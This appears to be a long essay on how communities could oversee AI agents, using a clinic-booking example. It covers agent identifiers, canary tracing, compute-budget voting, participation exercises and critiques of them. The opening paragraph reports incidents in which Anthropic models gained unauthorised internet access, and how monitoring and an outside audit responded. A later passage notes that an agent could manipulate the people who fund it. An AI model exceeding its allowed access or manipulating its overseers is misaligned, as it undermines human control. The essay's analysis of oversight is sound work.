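Developers have by far the best access. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity for signs of internet access. An AI model then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged records and found no further case as severe as the four already known. No outsider could have done this without the company's help. Anthropic's checks before release had missed the problem, partly because the company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted targets. It has since added one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes other changes, such as more thorough monitoring and stricter requirements for outside firms that test unreleased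 models.

Anthropic's change of mind between July and September is a good argument for **independent audits**, since a company's first explanation of its own incident may be wrong. It has agreed to let METR, an evaluation organisation, investigate all four incidents. METR may read records from outside the period of the incidents, and staff may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides consent. This access is unusually broad, but a company that grants access by contract could refuse it next time. From 2028, Illinois will require audits of the largest developers, but a patients' group still couldn't order an audit of a booking agent.

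**Identifiers** would help with the problem the Philadelphia police had. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) argues that training agents to behave well is not enough, just as road safety depends on traffic lights as well as driving lessons. It proposes three connected tools. *Identity binding* links an agent to a person or company, as a number plate links a car to its owner. *Certification* verifies claims about a particular agent, such as which tools it can use and how much autonomy it is allowed, and lets someone revoke those claims later. An *agent ID* carries this information so that others can check it.

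Binding an agent to a patient doesn't require publishing her name. Chan and colleagues suggest that the agent's ID might reveal her identity only to authorised parties, or confirm only that a real person is responsible. To enforce a one-slot limit, an intermediary could tell the clinic only that two bookings belong to the same patient. A public register could also list each agent's tools and the company responsible for it. The main obstacle is adoption, since an ID is useless to a clinic whose software can't read it. Chan and colleagues point out that tools for undoing an agent's actions, by contrast, help even if few people adopt them.

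*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace an agent without registering every agent in advance. An authority puts a distinctive piece of text, called a canary, where the agent will read it, and the company that supplies the agent uses the text to identify the owner. In tests on real agents, simple canaries worked almost perfectly when nobody was trying to avoid detection. A more robust kind can still be detected after someone paraphrases the text, and an owner who tries to filter it out makes the agent worse at its task. The clinic could use this after an agent had done something harmful, but it probably wouldn't want to trace every booking.

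**Complaints** are the only check on the list open to every patient, and they are the easiest to dismiss. A woman who finds no free appointments can report a 14-day wait, but she can't show that agents caused it. The clinic could make complaints more useful by publishing how many slots agents held each week and how many they released too late for anyone else to use. If forty patients complained about the same week, residents could then compare the complaints with that week's figures.

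### Testing agents against public preferences

All these checks compare an agent's behavior with a rule or with its developer's claims. An evaluation could instead compare it with what people have said they want. The Collective Intelligence Project announced in 2025 that it was building a "Representative Agent Evaluation Framework" for this purpose. The framework is meant to use answers from the Global Dialogues surveys to test, among other things, how agents balance asking permission with working quickly. The announcement includes no results and no explanation of how the scoring will work.

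Scoring agents is difficult even for a simple preference. About eight in ten respondents wanted agents to ask before acting in high-stakes settings, but an agent that asked eight times out of ten would satisfy hardly anyone. It should either ask every time, as the majority wants, or learn which users belong to the minority. Because the surveys asked little about people other than the user, an agent could also match every recorded preference and still hold three slots.

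### Governing an agent through its computing budget

Even a perfect check on whether agents keep to the rules doesn't give residents the power to change anything. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes a mechanism that would give them that power by letting a community decide at regular intervals whether an agent may run and how much computing power it gets. Each period has six steps.

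1. An outside process certifies a safety ceiling on the agent's computing power. The deployer commits to the thresholds for approval and deposits a bond.
2. Residents, each verified as a separate person, stake a special currency on authorising the agent or on halting it. The agent itself has none to stake.
3. At the deadline, a formula converts the stakes into support and opposition.
4. If support is high enough, the agent receives a digital licence for a certain amount of computing. The hardware stops it when the budget runs out or the licence expires.
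5. Verifiers establish what the agent did. Anyone who disputes a finding of harm can challenge it and appeal.
6. The accounts are settled and the next period begins. Stakes are spent if the agent ran, and returned with a bonus for early contributors if it didn't. If the agent caused verified harm, the deployer loses its bond to the objectors who suffered it.

The formula, borrowed from a method of funding public projects, gives more weight to many small stakes than to one large one:

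support = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²,

where each *c* is one person's stake. In an example from the paper, five supporters stake 4 each and one objector stakes 36. Support is (5 × 2)² = 100 and opposition is 36, so the agent has net support of 64 although its opponent staked more than all its supporters together. If nine objectors had staked 4 each instead, the same total of 36 would have counted as (9 × 2)² = 324 and stopped the agent. This is also why the mechanism needs verified identities, since one person posing as nine would multiply her influence by nine.

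The agent's budget rises with its net support, up to a safety ceiling that no amount of support can raise. The agent needs more net support to start than to continue, so that small changes of opinion don't keep switching it on and off. Suppose it needs 50 to start and 20 to continue, leaving aside a separate minimum for support alone. If one of the five supporters drops out, net support falls to 64 − 36 = 28, and the agent continues, normally with a smaller budget. If another leaves, net support falls to zero, and the agent stops and needs 50 to start again. Chandra and colleagues recommend that a halt mean a pause and a review, partly so that opponents can't use it as an instant kill switch.

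They prove several results about this model. People whom the agent harms never gain by staking in its favour. People who benefit from the agent have no reason to oppose it if their stake plus their possible bonus is no more than the agent is worth to them. Staking early is the best choice as long as others don't react to the timing. Under further assumptions, the agent runs if and only if its support, weighted for breadth, clears the thresholds.

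Those assumptions are demanding. The last result requires everyone to know how much the agent helps or harms everyone else, and relies on a property of the bonus scheme that Chandra and colleagues take from earlier work. The model also assumes that somebody can verify identities, certify the ceiling and judge harm reliably. Hardware can confirm which model ran and how much computing it used, but not whether a patient suffered. The paper reports no trial with people or agents.

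Chandra and colleagues consider manipulation the central unsolved problem. An agent could persuade the people who decide its budget, or behave well mainly to win their support. Wealth is also a problem. They write that the formula filters it out, but later concede that the correction is only partial. In their example, one objector able to stake 121 would outweigh all five supporters.

A more practical fault in the compensation rules is that only people who staked against the agent can receive any money. A patient who never heard about the vote, or couldn't afford to stake anything, would get nothing even if a court-like process agreed that the agent had harmed her. The deployer's liability would also be capped at its bond as long as it kept within the authorised limits. Chandra and colleagues include this cap to attract companies to the scheme, but if the bond is small, companies could use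 the scheme to avoid paying in full for harm their agents cause.

### Which agents a community could govern this way

Chandra and colleagues give five main tests of whether an agent suits the mechanism. They reject personal assistants because each has a single principal, but an agent that allocates a city's resources passes all five. The table explains the tests and applies them to both kinds of agent.

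| Test | City's resource-allocation agent | A patient's booking agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Bounded:** is it clear who the stakeholders are? | Yes: the city's residents | No: it may book at any clinic, alongside any patients |
| **Reversible:** can people undo its effects? | Yes: next week's allocation can correct this week's | Partly: it can release a slot, but not recover a specialist's idle hour |
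| **Compute-scaled:** does less computing mean less impact? | Yes: it makes fewer allocations | Hardly: holding three slots takes little more computing than holding one |
| **Contested:** do some people want it to run and others want it stopped? | Yes: districts compete for the same resource | Yes, if other patients count |
| **Attestable:** can someone credibly establish the outcome? | Yes: for example, whether the power stayed on | Partly: records show the slots held, but not who waited because of them |

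They also require that the agent operate repeatedly and that the community have the standing to authorise it. They reject personal assistants too quickly, since an agent with one principal can still affect many other people. The booking agent still doesn't meet their requirements, mainly because its stakeholders have no clear boundary and its computing budget has little to do with the harm. A clinic's own scheduling agent would meet them better, because the clinic knows its patients and keeps the records.

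Even where residents' stakes determine whether an agent runs and how much, residents can't tell it to hold one slot instead of three. A town that wanted a different rule would have to withhold computing power from the agent until its deployer offered one.

### Workers and shared resources

Older institutions give people more direct control over rules. In Germany, an employer with an elected works council needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. If a private clinic wanted a scheduling agent that logged how quickly each receptionist worked, the council could insist on limits to the logging. Council members don't have to stake anything, and they can negotiate over particular functions instead of accepting or rejecting the whole system. But the council represents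 employees, so patients would have no seat on it.

Users of a shared resource sometimes make the rules themselves. Laukkonen and colleagues cite the work of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom when they argue for community control over AI. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes a fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where the best sites were scarce and the fishers fought over them. They eventually listed the sites, drew lots for them each September and moved along by one site every day, so that everyone had a turn at the good ones. The fishers' problem was much like the town's, with fishing sites in place of appointments.

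The fishers could easily enforce this rule because a man who found somebody else on his site knew at once who had broken it. A patient who finds no free slots doesn't know whom to blame. Identifiers and published figures on held slots would give the town some of the visibility that the fishers had without any extra measures. The works councils and the fishery both suggest that people need to be able to see a breach, and to change a particular rule without shutting everything down, although neither was designed for AI agents.

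### When a new tool needs a new decision

An agent that gains a tool may no longer match the description that residents approved. But if every software update required a vote, residents would soon stop voting. The description should change whenever the agent can do something new without asking. Another public decision is needed only when the change affects people other than the user, as in these examples for the booking agent.

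| Change | New description? | Who should decide? |
|---|---|---|
| **Faster search of the same calendars** | No | The developer |
| **Permission to read the user's diary** | Yes | The user |
| **Permission to pay for appointments under $200** | Yes | The user, within the clinic's rules |
| **A tool for swapping slots with other patients' agents** | Yes | The clinic and its patients |
| **A new underlying model** | Yes, after repeating the tests | The clinic and its patients, if the agent now treats others differently |
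| **Ten times as many users** | Yes | The clinic and its patients |

The last change involves no new tool, but it could lengthen everyone's wait, so a register should record roughly how many people use each agent. A serious incident should also prompt a new decision, even if the agent's tools haven't changed.

Deployers won't always announce such changes. A certificate that lapses when an agent gains a tool, like the autonomy certificates Feng and colleagues propose, would help. The clinic's system could refuse the agent until somebody reviewed it, or let it continue with the new tool switched off. The expiry date in Chandra and colleagues' scheme would be a second safeguard. If permission to book lapsed every six months, the deployer would have to return to the clinic and its patients even when nobody had noticed a change.

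## How much influence does participation give the public, and how much should it?

A permission that lapsed every six months would give the clinic a regular reason to ask its patients about booking agents. Their answers would have influence only if they led the clinic to do something it wouldn't otherwise have done, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether they had. For example, if the clinic already planned a one-slot limit and its patients voted for one, the rule would match the vote even though the vote had changed nothing.

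### What became of the main exercises

The table lists any such changes after the best-known exercises on AI, few of which dealt with agents. The last column gives each exercise's band on Arnstein's ladder, based on who could make the final decision rather than the quality of the discussion.

| Exercise | Who set the question | Promise to act | Known change | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Meta's Community Forums, 2022–2025** | Meta, with Stanford | None traced | None traced | Tokenism |
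| **OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI, 2023** | OpenAI and the teams it funded | None traced | Prototypes of ways to consult people | Tokenism |
| **Collective Constitutional AI, 2023** | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | None traced for Claude | A research model, and one principle for Claude 3 | Shared power over the research model, tokenism for Claude |
| **OpenAI's collective alignment survey, 2025** | OpenAI | No: staff kept the decision | Clearer wording in the Model Spec | Tokenism |
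| **Industry-Wide Forum on agents, 2025** | Six companies, with Stanford | None traced | None traced | Tokenism |
| **Deliberative poll on Colorado's AI law, 2025** | Stanford | None traced | None traced in the 2026 law | Tokenism |
| **NIST's consultation on agent security, 2026** | NIST | None traced | Guidance of the kind requested, much of it already planned | Tokenism |
| **Snohomish County's assembly, 2026** | The county | None traced | None traced so far | Tokenism, unless the county has to act |

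"None traced" does not mean that participation had no influence. A company may have changed a product without saying why, and the county has had little time to act on its assembly's recommendations.

Collective Constitutional AI gave the public the most influence, because participants' votes largely determined the principles researchers used to train a model. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added a principle on disability rights that came from this work. But in her August 2026 essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore objects that the company's 2026 constitution had no such public input. *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short* adds that in Collective Constitutional AI, the public's principles informed only part of the model's training, and participants had to accept everything else as it was.

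Landemore advised OpenAI's 2023 programme, which chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants. She writes that it never led to anything close to what a company of OpenAI's reach could support. This fairly describes its scale, although OpenAI later surveyed people itself.

The influence of OpenAI's 2025 survey is the easiest to judge, because the company published what participants wanted and which changes it refused. Publishing the refusals makes OpenAI look worse than a company that published only a favourable summary. To be sure that participants influenced a decision, outsiders would also need to know what the company planned before it asked them. The clinic could show this by publishing its draft rule before the vote and afterwards explaining any difference between the draft and the final rule.

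### What practitioners say

*Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence from inside companies, based on interviews with 12 people between September 2022 and January 2023. Nine worked at AI companies, from start-ups to large firms, and three were outside specialists. The researchers had sent 47 personal invitations, and many of those who accepted were already interested in public participation.

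These people thought participation was good for society, and some thought it was good for business too. Yet most could not say much about what their own company did, and tended to list methods they had heard of instead. They mentioned consultation most often, usually with experts rather than the public. Since enthusiasts would be the most likely to know of any participation at their companies, Groves and colleagues conclude there was probably little of it. Where participation did happen, participants had no power to make decisions.

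The interviewees described several obstacles.

- **Cost.** Participation takes time and money, and its benefits are hard to measure. One interviewee wanted to do more but gave priority to making language models truthful.
- **Responsibility.** It was often unclear who should lead this work. Those who took it on could find themselves at odds with the rest of the company, which didn't reward them for it.
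- **Exploitation.** Many worried about using disadvantaged people's knowledge for marketing. Some held back because they felt unable to do the work properly.
- **Secrecy.** Companies had little reason to publish their methods, which they might regard as intellectual property.
- **Lack of context.** It is harder to ask people about a general-purpose model than about a product with a clear use. One forum on the general benefits and harms of AI lacked focus, and the company saw no useful effect.

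The last obstacle should be smaller for many agents. Patients, for example, can say a lot about an agent that books their appointments, even if they have no opinion about the model it runs on.

One interviewee said that after a well-funded project, the company told them to "go back and get a different answer" from the participants. A single anecdote can't show how common this is, but it shows that a company can interfere after people have spoken as well as when it chooses the question.

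Groves and colleagues also placed the methods on Arnstein's ladder, with citizens' juries under citizen power and surveys under nonparticipation. This can mislead, because a method's power depends on how its result is used. A jury whose verdict the clinic may ignore has less power than a postal survey whose result the clinic must adopt. They also describe a five-level scale for decisions about data, which runs from informing people, through consulting, involving and collaborating with them, to empowering them to decide. This scale can mislead in the same way if an organiser picks a level by the meeting's format, so the organiser should state the level in advance as a commitment, such as "we will adopt whatever rule wins" or "we will reply to every recommendation within 60 days".

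These interviews took place before most of the exercises in the table. More recent accounts come from people who ran such programmes, and are opinions rather than studies. Rose, who worked on Meta's forums, recalls that many early initiatives seemed "nice to have" and were easy to keep separate from a company's main decisions. Siu (2025), in *Let the Public Govern AI*, calls for public input to become a systematic part of governance because voluntary experiments are not enough. She helps run the Stanford forums, so she has an interest in expanding them, but she is also admitting a limit of her own work. Companies now consult more people and publish more about it than Groves and colleagues found, but none of these accounts describes a company that has given participants the final say over a product.

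### Don't elected governments already represent the public?

People use "democratising AI" to mean both wider access to AI and shared control over it. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes one version of shared control, in which more people directly take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that this duplicates existing institutions, uses resources in a way that leads to injustice, and is the wrong remedy for the injustices that motivate it. An evening meeting about booking agents, for example, would favour residents who have free evenings.

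Himmelreich's more fundamental argument concerns legitimacy. As *Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) reconstructs it, participation is so demanding that it needs a special justification, such as coercive power or pervasive effects on people's lives. Himmelreich thinks AI adds neither, because a court that uses AI is coercive by virtue of being a court, and the pervasive effects come from the structure of society.

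Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people can no longer opt out of AI, because hospitals, banks and courts depend on it. They also argue that no one can separate a system's effects from those of the society around it, because developers build choices into the system, such as what counts as fair. The town example supports the first point. A patient who has never used an agent still waits longer because other patients' agents hold slots, and she can't opt out of that.

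But this reply shows only that somebody accountable to the patient should control booking agents. A legislature could do that, just as it regulates air pollution, which people can't opt out of either. The case for further participation depends on what elected bodies leave undone. At present no American or European law deals with slot-holding, and developers write most of the rules that agents follow. In *We need to democratize AI*, Landemore and Tasioulas say they think governments are too slow to keep up and want citizens' assemblies to hold AI companies to account.

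Himmelreich would instead improve government by making administrative and executive decision-making more democratic. In the town, this might mean that a health authority has to publish its draft rule, hear objections and answer them. That still involves participation, so the two sides are closer than the title of his paper suggests, and disagree mainly about where participation belongs. His approach is more convincing for rules that a public body can enforce, and is less useful while a company in another country sets the agent's defaults.

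### Cover for decisions already made

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Sloane, Moss and colleagues warn of "participation-washing" and distinguish three kinds of participation. In participation as *work*, people improve a system by using it, often without knowing it or being paid. For example, someone who identifies traffic lights to prove she is human may be labelling training data. In participation as *consultation*, experts ask for views in short projects. Participation as *justice* is a lasting partnership that benefits both sides.

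A patient who corrects her agent's mistakes might be working for its developer in this sense. Sloane and colleagues recommend that companies ask such people for consent, let them opt out and offer to pay them. They add that consultation loses its value as a product spreads. If a developer consulted patients in one town and then sold the agent in four hundred, almost everyone affected would live in a town the developer had not consulted.

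Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), most of whom worked at Google or DeepMind, also warn in *Power to the People?* that companies could co-opt participation for their own purposes.

Making participation compulsory would not guarantee the public any influence. Sloane and colleagues note that when cities require workshops before they approve a building, the workshops can become a performance in which experts ignore what people say. Requiring institutions to respond to the public is more useful than requiring them to hold meetings. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* similarly warns, based on studies from the United States and Singapore, that online participation can produce plenty of activity but little influence unless an institution commits to act. Maas and Moreno Inglés add that people need the option of refusing a system altogether,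 which organisers seldom offer. For example, a clinic that asks only how many appointment slots agents may hold does not let people choose to exclude agents.

### Technical knowledge and speed

Most people know little about how AI works, and discussion only partly changes that, as the forum on AI glasses showed. *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short* objects that the statements Americans wrote for Anthropic's experiment included "AI should be more convenient", which gives a developer almost no guidance.

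Rose says the public should define values and priorities and experts should carry them out. This is a good starting point, but technical details can also determine who benefits. For example, whether a hold lasts two hours or eight determines whether holds are useful to shift workers, even though it looks like a setting for an engineer to choose.

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, divide the choice of a rule more finely into identifying the relevant reasons, judging how strong each one is, and combining them into a verdict. Experts and the public could share any of these steps. For instance, patients might list what matters to them about waiting, and doctors might add a medical risk that no patient had thought of.

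Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* describes a more ambitious plan, in which a council of 100 people from across the United States would serve for two years. After three months of training, they would choose three AI constitutions from a pool of candidates rather than draft their own. Choosing is easier than drafting, but it gives a lot of power to whoever supplies the candidates. If every constitution in the pool let agents hold three slots, the council could not choose a limit of one. Experts from government and industry would also compile the training materials, so critics of the industry should help write them.

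**Speed** is a more serious problem, since a developer can change an agent overnight. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could set the limits within which officials may act quickly before an emergency occurs, and judge afterwards whether they acted legitimately. The town could decide today that the clinic may suspend any agent for a week if waits suddenly rise, and review each suspension later. This works for foreseeable problems but gives little guidance on unexpected ones.

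DemocracyNext's *AI governance* responds to the objection that deliberation is slow by suggesting that it could slow decisions just enough to make them legitimate and safe. This is reasonable if the agent is not released until the decision is made. If the agent is already on sale, a slow process leaves the developer's rule in force, which is what a company that dislikes the likely result would want.

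### People in other countries

Everyone who wrote principles for Anthropic's experiment was American, but Claude has users in at least 159 countries. Maas and Moreno Inglés accept that involving the people a system affects is a bigger task when the system reaches more of them. A medical tool affects a fairly narrow group, while ChatGPT affects people all over the world.

Even a random sample of 1,000 people from the whole world would include about 40 Americans and, on average, fewer than one Dane, so it could estimate world opinion but not show what Danes think. An average of the Indian and American answers in the forum on AI glasses, for example, would have described neither country well. A worldwide majority might also have no good claim to decide how a Danish clinic runs its queue.

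The best reply is to ask the people whom each rule would cover. A clinic's patients can decide how many slots an agent may hold there, whichever country the agent's developer is in. A developer's worldwide default needs input from more countries and should leave room for local rules. This still leaves out people elsewhere who are harmed by a local decision. If one town banned holds, for example, agents might hold more slots in the next town.

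### Landemore and Tang's case for stronger participation

Landemore proposes a global process in three tiers. AI companies would first use their own models to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. The companies would produce a draft constitution within months, so that the world would have at least that if time ran out. People would then test and revise the draft in live online discussions. Finally, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could approve, change or replace the draft.

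The result would have no legal force. Landemore expects it to gain influence as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did, because governments and campaigners would cite it and violators would damage their reputations. According to Lawfare's summary of an October 2026 episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws*, she discussed why elected officials, technical experts and AI companies should not make these decisions alone.

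The first tier is the weakest, because it depends on the companies whose power it is supposed to limit. It would also miss people who don't use AI, including many of the patients who still phone the clinic. Landemore concedes this, and cites an Economist investigation that found 25 leading models often had more extreme values than the average person in 88 countries. She replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations corrected them. In many countries that correction took more than a century, and a draft that became the default could be similarly hard to change.

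She and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, make a related proposal about the race to build more powerful AI. Their essay, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), compares the race to a *stag hunt*, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, so each hunter will cooperate if he is assured that the others will. Landemore and Tang think evaluators who work for AI companies and apply the companies' own thresholds can't give that assurance to a rival company or government. They want a global citizens' assembly that is independent of companies and governments.

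The comparison depends on whether a company would prefer a shared slowdown to a lead of its own, and a company that thinks the danger is small might not. The town's problem is not a stag hunt, because a patient gains by having her agent hold extra slots even when she is certain that no other patient's agent will. Assurance about other patients would therefore not give her a reason to stop.

Tang's record in government is the main practical evidence for this approach. According to Rose, Tang found that new digital tools, together with changes in values and communication, raised trust in Taiwan from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020. Taiwan also elected a new government in 2016, so participation can't explain all of the increase.

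The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy focuses too much on random selection and deliberation, and should study lasting publics that shape collective behaviour. A patients' association is a small example. It would still exist a year after an assembly on booking agents had ended, and could complain if the clinic broke its promise. The assembly could recommend a rule, and the association could later check what happened to it.

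### Three grounds for participation

Many of these disputes arise because people want participation for different reasons. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) lists several motives from earlier work, including learning from participants, fair procedure and giving power to people who have less of it. These motives correspond roughly to three grounds for participation: better decisions, fairness to affected people and the right to rule.

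Participation may improve decisions because patients may know things that developers don't, such as why a shift worker can't answer within two hours. Condorcet's jury theorem provides a statistical argument as well. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 2% of the time.

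Steingrüber and Baum point out that real voters rarely meet these conditions, although weaker versions of the theorem exist. A group of experts could use the same argument. The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer, which is hard to reconcile with another common argument for democracy, that nobody can be sure whether moral questions have correct answers. It is therefore better suited to deciding whether two-hour holds would shorten the average wait than to deciding whose wait matters most.

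**Fairness to affected people.** A patient who loses a clinic appointment because of a rule has a claim to be heard, even if she has nothing new to say and the rule stays the same. The strength of a person's claim depends on how much the decision affects her, not on where she lives or whether she is a typical citizen. A woman from the next town who depends on the clinic has a stronger claim than a resident who never goes there.

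Whoever writes an agent's rules may be exercising power over people who never agreed to it. Steingrüber and Baum argue that if we knew which rules were correct, that knowledge could justify imposing them. Because reasonable people disagree about which rules are correct and nobody can settle the question, supporters of democracy instead propose to justify the rules politically, by giving the people bound by them a say.

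Steingrüber and Baum think this argument is strongest as a complaint about coercion, but that it holds only if four conditions are met. An AI system's rules must be able to coerce its users, the coercion must be illegitimate unless justified, a democratic process must be able to justify it, and expert decisions must be unable to. The booking agent shows why the first condition is uncertain. An agent that refuses to hold a second slot hardly coerces a patient who can phone the clinic herself, but she has no alternative if the clinic accepts bookings only through that agent. Steingrüber and Baum suggest combining expert judgement with public input and adding safeguards against AI monopolies, which would also make it easier for users to switch to another system.

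They also answer Schuster and Kilov's criticism of the leading alignment methods by arguing that these methods put values into a model regardless of who chose the values. A developer could train an agent on a constitution that a philosopher wrote or on one that a town had voted for, and only the way the values were chosen would be more or less democratic.

Each ground would lead the town to organise participation differently.

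| Ground | Who should take part | What power they need | Sign that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Better decisions** | People with varied and relevant experience, such as receptionists and shift workers | A chance to give advice before the clinic decides | Waits become shorter and fewer patients miss urgent care |
| **Fairness to affected people** | Anyone whose wait may change, including people who phone and patients from other towns | A hearing, an explanation and a way to challenge the rule | Patients who lose out can find out why and get a reply |
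| **The right to rule** | Everyone bound by the rule, as equals or through representatives they can hold to account | The final decision, including whether to allow agents | The clinic and the developer can't overturn the result by themselves |

A participation exercise can succeed on one ground, such as improving decisions, and fail on another, such as legitimacy. Collective Constitutional AI produced a less biased model, which is evidence that public input can improve decisions. Landemore goes further and says it shows that public input "doesn't just confer legitimacy". But lower bias scores aren't evidence that the exercise conferred legitimacy, and a thousand Americans had no obvious right to set rules for users in other countries.

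Most company forums suit the first ground because they collect advice from a varied group, which a company can use to improve its product without giving up any control. The clinic could likewise ask twenty patients to try the agent, without needing a representative sample or a binding vote. But if it then told the other patients that they had to accept a one-slot limit because "the public" had chosen it, it would be claiming authority over them based only on a product test.
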